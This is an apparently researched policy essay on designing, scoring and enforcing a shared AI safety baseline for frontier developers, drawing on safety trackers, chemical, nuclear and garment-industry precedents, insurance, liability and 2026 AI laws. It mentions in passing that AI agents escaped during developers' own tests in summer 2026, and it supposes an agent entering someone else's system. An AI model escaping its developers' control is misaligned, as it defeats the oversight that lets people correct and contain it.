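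Before publication, each company should see its draft scores and have a fixed period, say two weeks, to correct factual mistakes. Salesforce, for example, claimed credit for a programme that pays people who report security flaws, but got no point in the White House study because it hadn't specified that the programme covered its AI systems. If it did, Salesforce could have cleared this up with a short note. But companies will only report errors that hurt them, so if nobody else could request corrections, scores would become inflated over time. Testers, former employees and anyone else with evidence should therefore also be able to challenge a score. The Future of Life Institute publishes an address for corrections that outsiders can use too.

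Scores should come with the evidence behind them. Wang and colleagues published all 480 of their scores with a reason and references for each, so readers can check the arithmetic. For example, the paper gives the average for protecting model weights as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Readers can trace the difference to Palantir, a data analytics company, only because they have the full table of results. The table gives Palantir 100%, but the paper also lists it among the companies that scored 0%. Counting it as zero gives 17%, and counting it as 100% gives 22.9%.

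Scorers need to repeat their assessments, because a single one can't show whether anything is improving. The Future of Life Institute publishes its index about twice a year, and Summer 2026 was the fourth edition. In that edition, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI's fall may not mean its practices got worse, because the new edition also added two indicators and one reviewer, and xAI had failed to answer the survey for the first time since the first edition. A tracker can add criteria and still allow a fair comparison if it also publishes a score based on the old ones alone. It should also compare each framework with its previous version, since developers leave many of their changes out of their own summaries.

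### Average adoption and full compliance

Even accurate scores can mislead if people use the wrong figure. Suppose a baseline has five criteria and covers three developers, A, B and C.

| Criterion | A | B | C | Developers that meet it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers get 20 working days | ✓ | | ✓ | 2 of 3 |
| Only staff who need the model weights can access them | ✓ | ✓ | | 2 of 3 |
| The developer reports serious incidents within three days | ✓ | ✓ | | 2 of 3 |
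| It publishes its risk thresholds | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 3 of 3 |
| It publishes a risk report with each new model | ✓ | ✓ | | 2 of 3 |
| Total | 5 | 4 | 2 | 11 of 15 |

Together, the three developers meet 11 of a possible 15 criteria, so average adoption is 73%. But a baseline is a minimum, and only A meets all of it. An industry body could truthfully announce that "adoption has reached 73%" when two of the three companies were below the baseline.

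The average is good for following progress because it shows how widely the practices have spread. If C adopted two more of them next year, the average would rise to 87%, but the number of developers that meet the baseline would stay at one. The number in full compliance shows whether every developer meets the baseline. The last column is more useful for deciding where to put pressure, since it shows that every developer publishes thresholds and that each of the other practices is missing at one developer. A hospital choosing a supplier needs the individual ticks, because if it mostly cares about outside testing, C is a better choice than B.

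The White House study shows the same gap on a larger scale. The sixteen companies met 53% of the indicators on average, but none met all 30. The Midas Project judged companies by whether they had met every component, so its verdict sounded harsher than an average would have.

A ranking also depends on how much each criterion counts. With equal weights, B gets 80% and C gets 40%. If outside testing counts four times as much as each of the other criteria, B gets four of eight points (50%) and C gets five (62.5%). C then moves into second place, even though the companies haven't changed and neither set of weights is wrong. The two tie when testing counts three times as much.

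Real rankings can be just as sensitive to weighting. SaferAI weighted four areas equally and scored Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%. Google DeepMind scored higher than Meta on risk treatment, which covers safeguards. If that area had counted double, Google DeepMind would have led by roughly 22% to 21%.

A developer that misses any criterion doesn't meet the baseline, however the criteria are weighted. A tracker for a minimum standard should therefore lead with how many developers meet every criterion. It should also publish each developer's mark on each criterion, so that readers who want a ranking can choose their own weights. Readers can't do this with the Future of Life Institute's index, because its experts each decided how much the indicators counted.

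### Letting developers report on themselves

A cheaper method is to have developers report their own practices. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a voluntary framework in which companies describe how they follow the Hiroshima code. In September 2025 it published a summary of their answers. The Future of Life Institute calls the summary one of the first comparative views of how companies govern AI and manage its risks.

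A developer knows far more about its own conduct than any outsider, and asking every developer the same questions makes their answers easier to compare. But developers also have every reason to judge themselves generously. Eight of the companies in the White House study had published accounts of how they were meeting their commitments, and Wang and colleagues sometimes disagreed with those accounts. Meta, for instance, cited publicly available material about its models as evidence that it had kept its promise to share information with governments and other companies. Self-reports are therefore useful as claims for somebody else to check. Wang and colleagues praise a page on which Anthropic lists its commitments next to what it has done about each, but they add that the page doesn't show that Anthropic has kept them.

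Governments have left much of this checking to others. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* criticises the declaration from the New Delhi summit in February 2026 for not setting up a way to track voluntary commitments. The week after the summit, Partnership on AI promised to track them itself. According to its *Building Momentum*, it will record what companies and governments agreed to at the London, Seoul, Paris and Delhi summits, and how far they have carried it out.

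The organisation plans to record actual practice in the Global AI Progress Hub, which will also track action that follows from summits. Participants will enter their own information. An annual report, "Global Responsible AI: Measures of Progress", will then assess it independently, using a method that people from several sectors help to design. The hub won't open to the public until spring 2027, so it is too early to judge whether the plan works.

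It makes sense for developers to supply the facts and for someone else to judge them, but a lot depends on who takes part. The early contributors named by Partnership on AI include BBC StoryWorks and a series on AI from the think tank New America, and neither organisation builds frontier models. Some partners are helping to pay for the work, and if a developer were one of them, the report would need to disclose that next to the developer's score. It would also help if the hub marked every entry as either "reported by the company" or "confirmed by someone else", because readers otherwise tend to treat a claim on an official-looking website as fact.

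### Companies that don't answer

Only five of the nine companies in the Summer 2026 index answered the survey: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. They also took the top five places.

This has at least two possible explanations. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer questions about it, in which case not answering is a reasonable warning sign. But answering can also raise a company's score by giving the experts more evidence, and one of the ten indicators on information sharing is whether the company answered the survey. Z.ai answered and finished fifth, 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which didn't. If every indicator in that area had counted equally, the difference between an A and an F on the survey indicator would have changed the overall score by about 0.07 points. The experts chose their own weights, so the real effect may have been larger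 or smaller, but the order of these two companies means little.

Industry scores can also come out too high, because a company that publishes no framework doesn't lower them the way a company with a poor one does. SaferAI could only score frameworks that existed, so it left out six companies, including Mistral and Zhipu, that had promised at Seoul to publish one and hadn't. Counting them as zeros would lower the median from 18% to about 14%.

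Trackers can handle this by marking each criterion "met", "not met" or "unknown" and reporting a range. Suppose a fourth developer, D, joins the earlier example and refuses to answer any questions. If D meets none of the five criteria, one developer in four meets the baseline and average adoption is 55%. If D meets all five, two in four meet the baseline and average adoption is 80%. The tracker would report average adoption as between 55% and 80%, because a single number would require guessing what D does.

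Developers might withhold evidence to be rated "unknown" rather than "not met". A well-worded baseline prevents this by requiring published evidence, so a company that doesn't publish it fails the criterion, whatever it does in private. Failing companies for this would have been unfair under most of the White House commitments, which never asked for evidence, but developers that sign up to the baseline would know about the requirement in advance.

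### Raters with views and funders of their own

Anyone who spends months scoring AI companies on safety probably has opinions about it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI, and that several of its experts share its concerns. One of the institute's indicators is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe. A company can be very careful and still disagree with that statement, so the indicator partly measures agreement with a political position.

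Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises companies that release open models. Its customers can adapt the models and add whatever safety controls they need, so Mistral's own safeguards may not be the only ones in place. The complaint has some merit for indicators such as whether a company stops users from removing safeguards. It has much less for testing a model before release or publishing a safety framework, which a company with open models can also do. A group that lets open developers help word the criteria can work out which ones the complaint applies to before it grades any company.

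SaferAI had a more specific conflict of interest, because it had helped write G42's framework, which it then ranked third, ahead of Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It discloses this in a note and publishes its reasons for every score, so readers can check whether it favored G42. It would have been better for someone else to score that framework.

Comparing several trackers gives some idea of how much the raters' opinions matter. Anthropic and OpenAI take the first two places in all three assessments that publish scores, although OpenAI leads in the White House study and Anthropic in the other two. The rankings differ more lower down. AI Lab Watch, an independent website, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind. The agreement at the top is reassuring, but less so than if the three assessments were fully independent. The Future of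 Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators on safety frameworks and some of its evidence, and all three teams relied heavily on what the companies had published.

The people scoring companies against a baseline could disclose who funds them and any past work for those companies, and step aside where they have a conflict. Two teams with different views, perhaps one from a campaign group and one from a business school, could also score the same evidence. If they disagree about a criterion, the most likely reason is that its wording is still too vague. Yes-or-no criteria would also help, because a rater who dislikes a company has much less room for bias when checking whether it did 20 days of testing than when choosing a letter grade for its "governance".

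Funding the tracker is a harder problem. A tracker that takes money from developers depends on the companies it scores, and one that relies on donors who fear AI will have trouble convincing companies that it is fair. A shared fund with several kinds of donors, like the one that could pay for outsiders' seats in the drafting group, would reduce both problems.

### Rewarding safety instead of paperwork

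Trackers that rely on published documents reward companies for publishing. A developer that protects its model weights well but publishes little about it scores worse than one that describes mediocre security at length. SaferAI also warns that public scores may encourage companies to make strong promises mainly for their reputation. If a tracker became influential, a company might hire policy writers before it hired people to test its models.

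This objection is right about what most trackers measure, though accountability does depend partly on disclosure. Trackers may also have some effect inside companies. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions". He is not a neutral judge of his own institute's survey, and internal discussions may not lead to safeguards. Still, more than half of the companies answered the survey, although there was hardly any interest at first.

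The simplest remedy is to record promises, disclosure and conduct in separate columns and never combine them into a total. A developer might then have a tick for promising 20 days of outside testing, another for publishing the dates, and a blank for conduct because nobody has asked the testers whether they got that time. Readers would see how much remains unchecked, and the developer would gain less from publishing another well-written policy.

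Checking whether a developer meets the baseline requires someone with access to the company. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It doesn't try to grade how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose enough. According to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, outsiders can't tell without independent auditing whether a company's practices are better or worse than its documents suggest.

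An auditor could check whether a developer meets the baseline. For the criterion on weights in the earlier example, it would get the list of everyone who can access them, compare it with their jobs, and search the access records for people who aren't on the list. For outside testing, it would compare the testers' logs with the dates the developer published. It could also pick a few criteria at random and visit at short notice, so that a developer couldn't prepare only for the checks it expected.

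The public tracker would show the criterion, the auditor's name and "met" or "not met", while the details stayed private. This addresses most of the worry about secrecy, since a thief learns very little from knowing that a company restricts access to its weights. The auditor would have to publish a "not met" as readily as a "met", and the developer shouldn't be able to end the contract because of a "not met".

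Auditors can still miss things, and they can only look at what a developer lets them see. A developer can refuse access unless a law requires it. If a developer refuses, whoever maintains the tracker should leave the conduct column blank and record the refusal next to it.

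## Giving the baseline consequences and revising it

A developer that falls below the baseline may not care what a public tracker shows if it has little to lose. AI safety is too new a field for us to know how much a developer must stand to lose before it cares. But other industries have had shared standards for decades, and researchers have measured what some of those standards achieved.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

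An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and the public blamed the whole chemical industry. The share of people with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the main American trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, started Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt. It had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices.

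The codes specified what companies should work on but not how much they had to achieve. One called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", which a company could satisfy by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed themselves once a year, and no outsider had to check the results. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it never had.

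In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether self-regulation works without penalties. They used the emissions that American factories must report to the government, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. For each year and branch of the industry, they estimated what a factory of a given size would normally emit and compared this with each factory's actual emissions. This let them check whether members of Responsible Care improved faster than similar companies outside it.

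Members were dirtier than comparable companies when the programme began, and from 1990 they improved more slowly. The difference in improvement was small, at 0.045 points a year on a scale where companies' yearly changes typically varied by about 0.4. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself, though this method can only detect an effect among companies that joined or left during the period. They therefore warn against saying that the programme slowed its members' improvement, and are more confident that it didn't speed it up.

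The industry as a whole did much better, cutting its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the ten years. After 1990, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about 2 points among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn outside pressure towards non-members. It's also possible that members reported their early emissions more fully, and so looked dirtier than they were.

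*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists three problems with self-regulation programmes. In adverse selection, companies with poor records join to share the others' good name. In moral hazard, members do the paperwork but skip the effort. In free riding, companies benefit from the industry's better reputation without contributing to it. *Policing Pollution* (Cunningham, 1994) had already found collective-action problems in Responsible Care. All of these problems could arise with an AI baseline, especially if "signatory" became a label that reassured customers.

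By 2002, Responsible Care had added a new management system and a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King cites a federal report that credits the research with directly helping Responsible Care. The bad results may therefore have improved it more than the original codes did, but only because someone could measure them.

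### Nuclear plants, garment factories and a review of forty initiatives

American nuclear power companies also regulate themselves, through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. King and Lenox report that the political scientist Joseph Rees judged the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. It had few members, they barely competed with each other, and a public regulator backed it. The institute twice gave its own assessment of a plant to the regulator, which carried out an inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown.

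The Bangladesh Accord relied on contracts. In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. The next month, clothing brands and trade unions signed a legally binding agreement on fire and building safety, which more than 200 brands eventually joined. Independent engineers inspected the factories, and the Accord published their reports. If a factory refused to make repairs, the signatory brands had to stop buying from it. The unions could take a brand to binding arbitration for breaking its promises. They did so twice, and one of the brands settled for $2.3 million. By the Accord's own count, factories fixed most of the hazards found in the first inspections.

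| | Responsible Care, 1990 to 1996 | Nuclear institute | Bangladesh Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checked | The companies themselves | The institute, with a public regulator behind it | Independent engineers |
| What a violator could lose | Its membership, in theory | Permission to run the plant | Orders, for a factory; money, for a brand |
| Reported result | No faster improvement than outsiders | Much lower risk of accidents | Most known hazards repaired |

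Trade unions helped to run the Accord, but MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) is strong evidence that including outsiders is not what makes a standard work. It examined forty multi-stakeholder initiatives that set human rights standards for companies, including how they checked compliance and handled complaints. All of them were meant to bring companies together with other groups, and MSI Integrity concluded that "this grand experiment has failed", as Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Rethinking MSIs* (2020) reports. In its view, the initiatives could be good places for learning and building trust, but nobody should rely on them to protect people's rights. Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic replied in *Rethinking MSIs* that it was too soon to give up on them.

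Giving outsiders seats helps a group write a better baseline but doesn't make anyone follow it. The unions in Bangladesh had a seat and could also take a brand to arbitration.

### How far these cases apply to AI

Responsible Care resembles the plan for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, in which companies would oversee themselves. There are far fewer frontier developers than chemical companies, so one that falls short would be easier to spot. But King and Lenox could show that the chemical industry was falling short only because the law made every factory report its emissions. They say a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI is probably one of them, so a weak baseline could fail for ten years without anyone being able to prove it.

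The nuclear case looks encouraging because that industry also had few companies. The big difference is that a frontier developer that delays a model by a month might lose customers to a rival, which didn't happen to nuclear plants that closed for repairs. AI would probably need a stronger regulator than nuclear power did to get the same effect.

The Accord had an advantage that no agreement among developers can copy, because the brands were punishing factories rather than themselves. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be an agreement among large customers, such as banks, hospitals and governments, to buy only from developers that meet the baseline. These customers would have less choice than the brands did, because there are only a handful of frontier developers, while Bangladesh had thousands of garment factories. Compliance would also be harder to judge, because researchers still disagree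 about how to test a frontier model, whereas engineers know what a safe staircase looks like.

These cases differ in too many ways to isolate why some standards worked and others didn't. But where the standard worked, someone other than the inspected companies could detect and penalize violations.

### Purchasing, insurance, audits and liability

A customer can make a voluntary criterion binding by putting it in a contract. A hospital could require its supplier to show at every renewal that outside testers got their 20 working days, and reserve the right to end the contract without penalty if they didn't. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, already advises businesses to review their contracts with AI developers for emerging safety and reporting obligations. A state government could do the same as the hospital for everything it buys. But a contract usually covers the product on sale, and the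 agents that escaped in summer 2026 escaped during developers' own tests, so the customer would also have to ask for terms on testing and incident reports.

Insurers can give developers a reason to follow the baseline by charging them lower premiums if they do. Suppose a developer has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $10 billion loss, so the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year. If following the baseline halves that chance, the insurer can cut the premium by up to $5 million. That would justify spending $2 million on extra tests, but it would hardly influence a developer that expects to lose $50 million from a late release. Insurers also have little data on losses from frontier models, so they would struggle to calculate the discount. And a pandemic would cause more damage than the developer or its insurer could pay for, so the premium wouldn't reflect the worst risk.

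Independent audits supply the evidence that customers and insurers need. But Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who previously led work on responsible AI at Meta, says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). For example, a contract could give the developer 60 days to fix any problems the auditor finds, and let the customer suspend payment until it does.

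Auditors also need a standard to audit against. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, says lawmakers must first define what an AI audit would measure and which standards would apply. A baseline written as criteria would meet this need. Lawmakers in Utah are also considering how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors, a problem that the baseline's wording alone can't solve.

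Liability means that a developer has to pay for harm it causes. In a negligence case, a court asks whether the company took reasonable care, and a victim's lawyer could point to a criterion that the company missed and every other developer met. A company that met the baseline could cite it as a defense. King and Lenox note that a chemical company could cite its membership of Responsible Care to show that it had followed accepted practice. If courts always accepted this defense, the baseline would protect developers from claims by people they had harmed.

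Courts don't have to accept that following common practice is reasonable care. In a 1932 American case, *The T.J. Hooper*, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Most tug owners didn't provide radios either, but the court held the owner liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. An AI baseline could include a statement that meeting it doesn't prove reasonable care. Developers would like the baseline less with that statement, but they could still rely on the rest of their safety record.

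### What the law requires in December 2026

A law can refer to a baseline, require its practices directly, or establish auditors to check them. The main laws so far do a little of each.

| Place | Law | Date | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Risk assessment, incident reports and security for the most capable models |
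| California | SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Published safety frameworks and incident reports |
| California | SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed in 2026 | Independent verification organisations; a registry of AI auditors |
| New York | RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Safety frameworks and incident reports |
| Illinois | Frontier safety law | Audits begin in 2028 | A yearly independent audit of compliance |
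| United States | FRONTIER Act | Still a bill | Risk plans, incident reports and independent verification |

The European Union has the closest link between a voluntary text and the law. A developer may rely on the EU's code of practice to show that it meets its duties under the AI Act, until a formal European standard replaces the code. A developer that doesn't sign the code has to show the Commission some other adequate way of complying. The Commission can still find that a signatory broke the Act.

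Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission must take the developer's commitments under the code into account when it sets the amount. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

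California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, puts its heaviest duties on developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. Developers generally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The large developers must also publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they approach national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million. A widely accepted baseline would presumably fall under one of those three headings. Developers would then have to describe their approach to it publicly, though they could say that they do something else.

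California's two newer laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, deal with auditors. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to Tam, Connecticut has taken a narrower approach, with rules on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection. Illinois comes closest to requiring the checks a baseline needs, but an audit of compliance with the law will be only as demanding as the law itself.

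No federal law does any of this yet. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with Democratic co-author Lori Trahan. The bill's duties would depend on the developer's size and include independent audits and ongoing assessments, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a House vote in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

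By December the bill was in some trouble. Trahan released an outline of a new version on 19 November, but the full text had still not appeared ten days later. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes. The changes would expand incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Democrats take control of the House in January, and Frank Pallone is in line to chair the committee that has the bill, according to *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (Keith, 2026). Any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses, so someone would have to reintroduce it. At a panel in Washington on 1 December, neither a Utah lawmaker nor a privacy advocate expected a comprehensive federal law within a year.

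### Limits on giving a private group public power

If a law requires developers to meet "the baseline", anyone who can revise the baseline can change what the law requires. American courts have long been uneasy about giving private groups this kind of power. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down an act that let the larger coal producers and a majority of miners set working hours for the whole industry. Four years later it accepted a different coal law, under which producers proposed prices and a public commission could approve, reject or change them. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, probably couldn't expel a firm before the government had a chance to review the decision.

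Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas applies this problem to AI in an August 2026 paper, *Move Fast and Delegate Things*. He gives the familiar reasons for delegating to private experts, their knowledge and speed, and adds that other countries may trust an independent evaluator more than an American agency. He considers this argument serious but incomplete. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), audited self-regulation has a history of "recurring failure modes and constitutional barriers" that its supporters may not fully acknowledge.

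The coal cases suggest a way to reduce the risk. A law could refer to the baseline as published on a particular date, so that later changes have no legal effect until a public agency adopts them. The private group could investigate a developer and recommend a fine, but the agency would decide whether to impose it. Both steps take time. If the agency needs six months to adopt each revision, the legal version will always be somewhat out of date, and developers may have to follow two texts at once.

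The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, instead sets a public standard, the "adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk", and licenses private organisations to verify that developers meet it. According to Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed this model and lobbies for it, the verifiers choose their own methods, and the government can revoke the licence of one whose work is inadequate. Competition might produce better tests, but developers might also prefer the least demanding verifier. Revoking a licence after an accident doesn't help the people already harmed. Fathom wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

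A voluntary baseline with no legal role avoids the constitutional problem entirely, but it also has the fewest consequences.

### Whether a voluntary baseline would displace legislation

Some people fear that a baseline would give politicians an excuse to do nothing. The history of the Chemical Manufacturers Association gives them some support. King and Lenox report that its founders wanted to protect members from harmful government regulation, and that it remained strongly committed to shielding the industry from outside intervention. They also point out that Responsible Care was driven by the threat to the industry's reputation, which a trade body can protect by changing public opinion rather than factory emissions. MSI Integrity concluded in 2020 that companies needed more effective regulation, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *MSI Integrity report finds corporate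 oversight initiatives fail* (2020).

Tam finds that the administration in Washington has mostly favoured voluntary safeguards such as the White House Accord, while bills with compulsory audits haven't passed. That is consistent with the fear, but an administration that dislikes regulation might have blocked those bills anyway.

What happened in the states suggests the opposite. Developers began publishing safety frameworks in 2023, and California, New York and Illinois still passed laws. California made publishing a framework a legal duty. A baseline can therefore supply the content of a law, so legislators don't have to invent their own test of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates already support disclosure and third-party auditing, and that this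 part of the debate could move quickly.

A shared baseline can supply a law with weak content as easily as strong. California's law still lets developers choose most of what goes into their frameworks. A paper that Bogen co-wrote for the Center for Democracy & Technology in September 2026 notes that industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights and liberties. If a legislature copied such a proposal, the law might not cover those harms for years.

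The danger is greatest if a national law copies a weak baseline and stops states from going further. As introduced, section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's outline changes this to "floor preemption", under which more protective state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Schruers argues that differing state rules cost small companies the most. A floor doesn't fully meet this objection, since a developer could still have to follow up to fifty sets of additions. But if states couldn't add to the national rule, it would have to be right the first time, which is hard to achieve in this field.

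Someone would also have to decide which state laws are more protective, as Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out. The answer may be unclear if one law gives testers more days and another gives them deeper access. Even the original bill lets states set conditions on what they buy, so a state that lost this argument could still write the stricter rule into its contracts.

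A group that wants its baseline to lead to legislation can say so in the text. With each edition, it could publish a list of the criteria it considers ready to become law. Legislators could ignore the list, but a developer that had signed it would find it awkward to tell them the criteria were unworkable.

### How to revise the baseline

King lists forums for negotiating new rules as one feature of more effective self-regulation. An AI baseline will need them more than most, because both the models and the tests change so quickly. Doug Fiefia, the Utah lawmaker on the December panel, said that "three years is a lifetime in AI". He was objecting to a three-year limit on state rules, but his point applies to a baseline too. A reasonable start would be to review the whole baseline every year and, every six months, to check any criterion that names a particular test.

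A serious incident should also trigger a review. When an agent enters somebody else's system, for example, the group could have 30 days to find out which of these is true:

- A criterion covered the danger and the developer ignored it. The text is fine, and the developer should face the agreed consequences.
- The developer met the criterion and the incident happened anyway. The group should rewrite the criterion.
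- No criterion covered the danger. The group should consider adding one.

Without this step, people tend to respond to every accident by writing a new rule, even when the company broke an existing one. The 30 days also give the group time to find out what happened before it votes.

For each change, the group would publish the old and new wording, whether the change strengthens or weakens the criterion, how each interest group voted, and why. Otherwise it could leave out material changes, as Zhu found developers often do. It should also give notice, perhaps 90 days, before a stricter criterion takes effect, except in an emergency.

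The group could then make it harder to weaken a criterion than to strengthen it. In the earlier group of 20, with five seats for each interest group, strengthening a criterion could require 14 votes and a majority in three of the four interest groups, while weakening one could require 16 votes and a majority in all four. If the developers wanted to cut outside testing from 20 days to ten, and persuaded all five governments and four evaluators but nobody from civil society, they would have 14 votes and three majorities. That would be enough to strengthen a criterion but not to weaken one, so they would still have to convince at least three civil society members.

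Proposals to loosen the baseline should be treated differently from proposals to tighten it because there is more pressure to loosen it. When competition gets fiercer, every developer wants shorter tests at the same time, and they all have staff to argue for them. The people who would suffer from a missed danger are scattered, and most don't know that a vote is taking place.

### What speaks against the higher bar

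Like ARI's proposed ban on lowering standards, the higher bar would let mistakes accumulate. Suppose the group adds five criteria a year and one of each year's five turns out to be useless. After five years, the baseline would contain five useless criteria, and three members of any one interest group could block their removal. Large developers will bear the cost, but a small company may not be able to, so the higher bar could gradually turn a safety baseline into the barrier to entry that critics of the standards authority already fear.

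Developers who know a criterion will be hard to remove will also fight harder to keep it out, or refuse to sign. A group that makes its baseline as easy to weaken as to strengthen might agree to try 20 days for a year, while one that makes weakening harder might never agree to more than ten. A rule meant to protect the baseline could therefore make it weaker.

It's also often unclear whether a change weakens the baseline. Replacing 20 days of testing the ordinary product with ten days of testing a version without safety measures cuts the time but might reveal more dangers. Whoever classifies the change decides how many votes it needs. The group could give this decision to an independent chair, or apply the higher voting threshold whenever one interest group says a change weakens the baseline. The second option would let any interest group block improvements.

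If a criterion proves dangerous, for example because the reports it requires help attackers, stopping their publication should not require 16 votes. The chair could suspend the criterion for 60 days, with a public explanation, while the group works on a replacement.

Expiry dates would solve much of the remaining problem. Criteria that depend on unsettled science could be marked provisional and lapse after 18 months unless members renew them by the ordinary vote. The higher voting threshold would then protect only the other criteria. However, this would give developers a good reason to argue that the science behind every inconvenient criterion is unsettled, which would be true of many of them.
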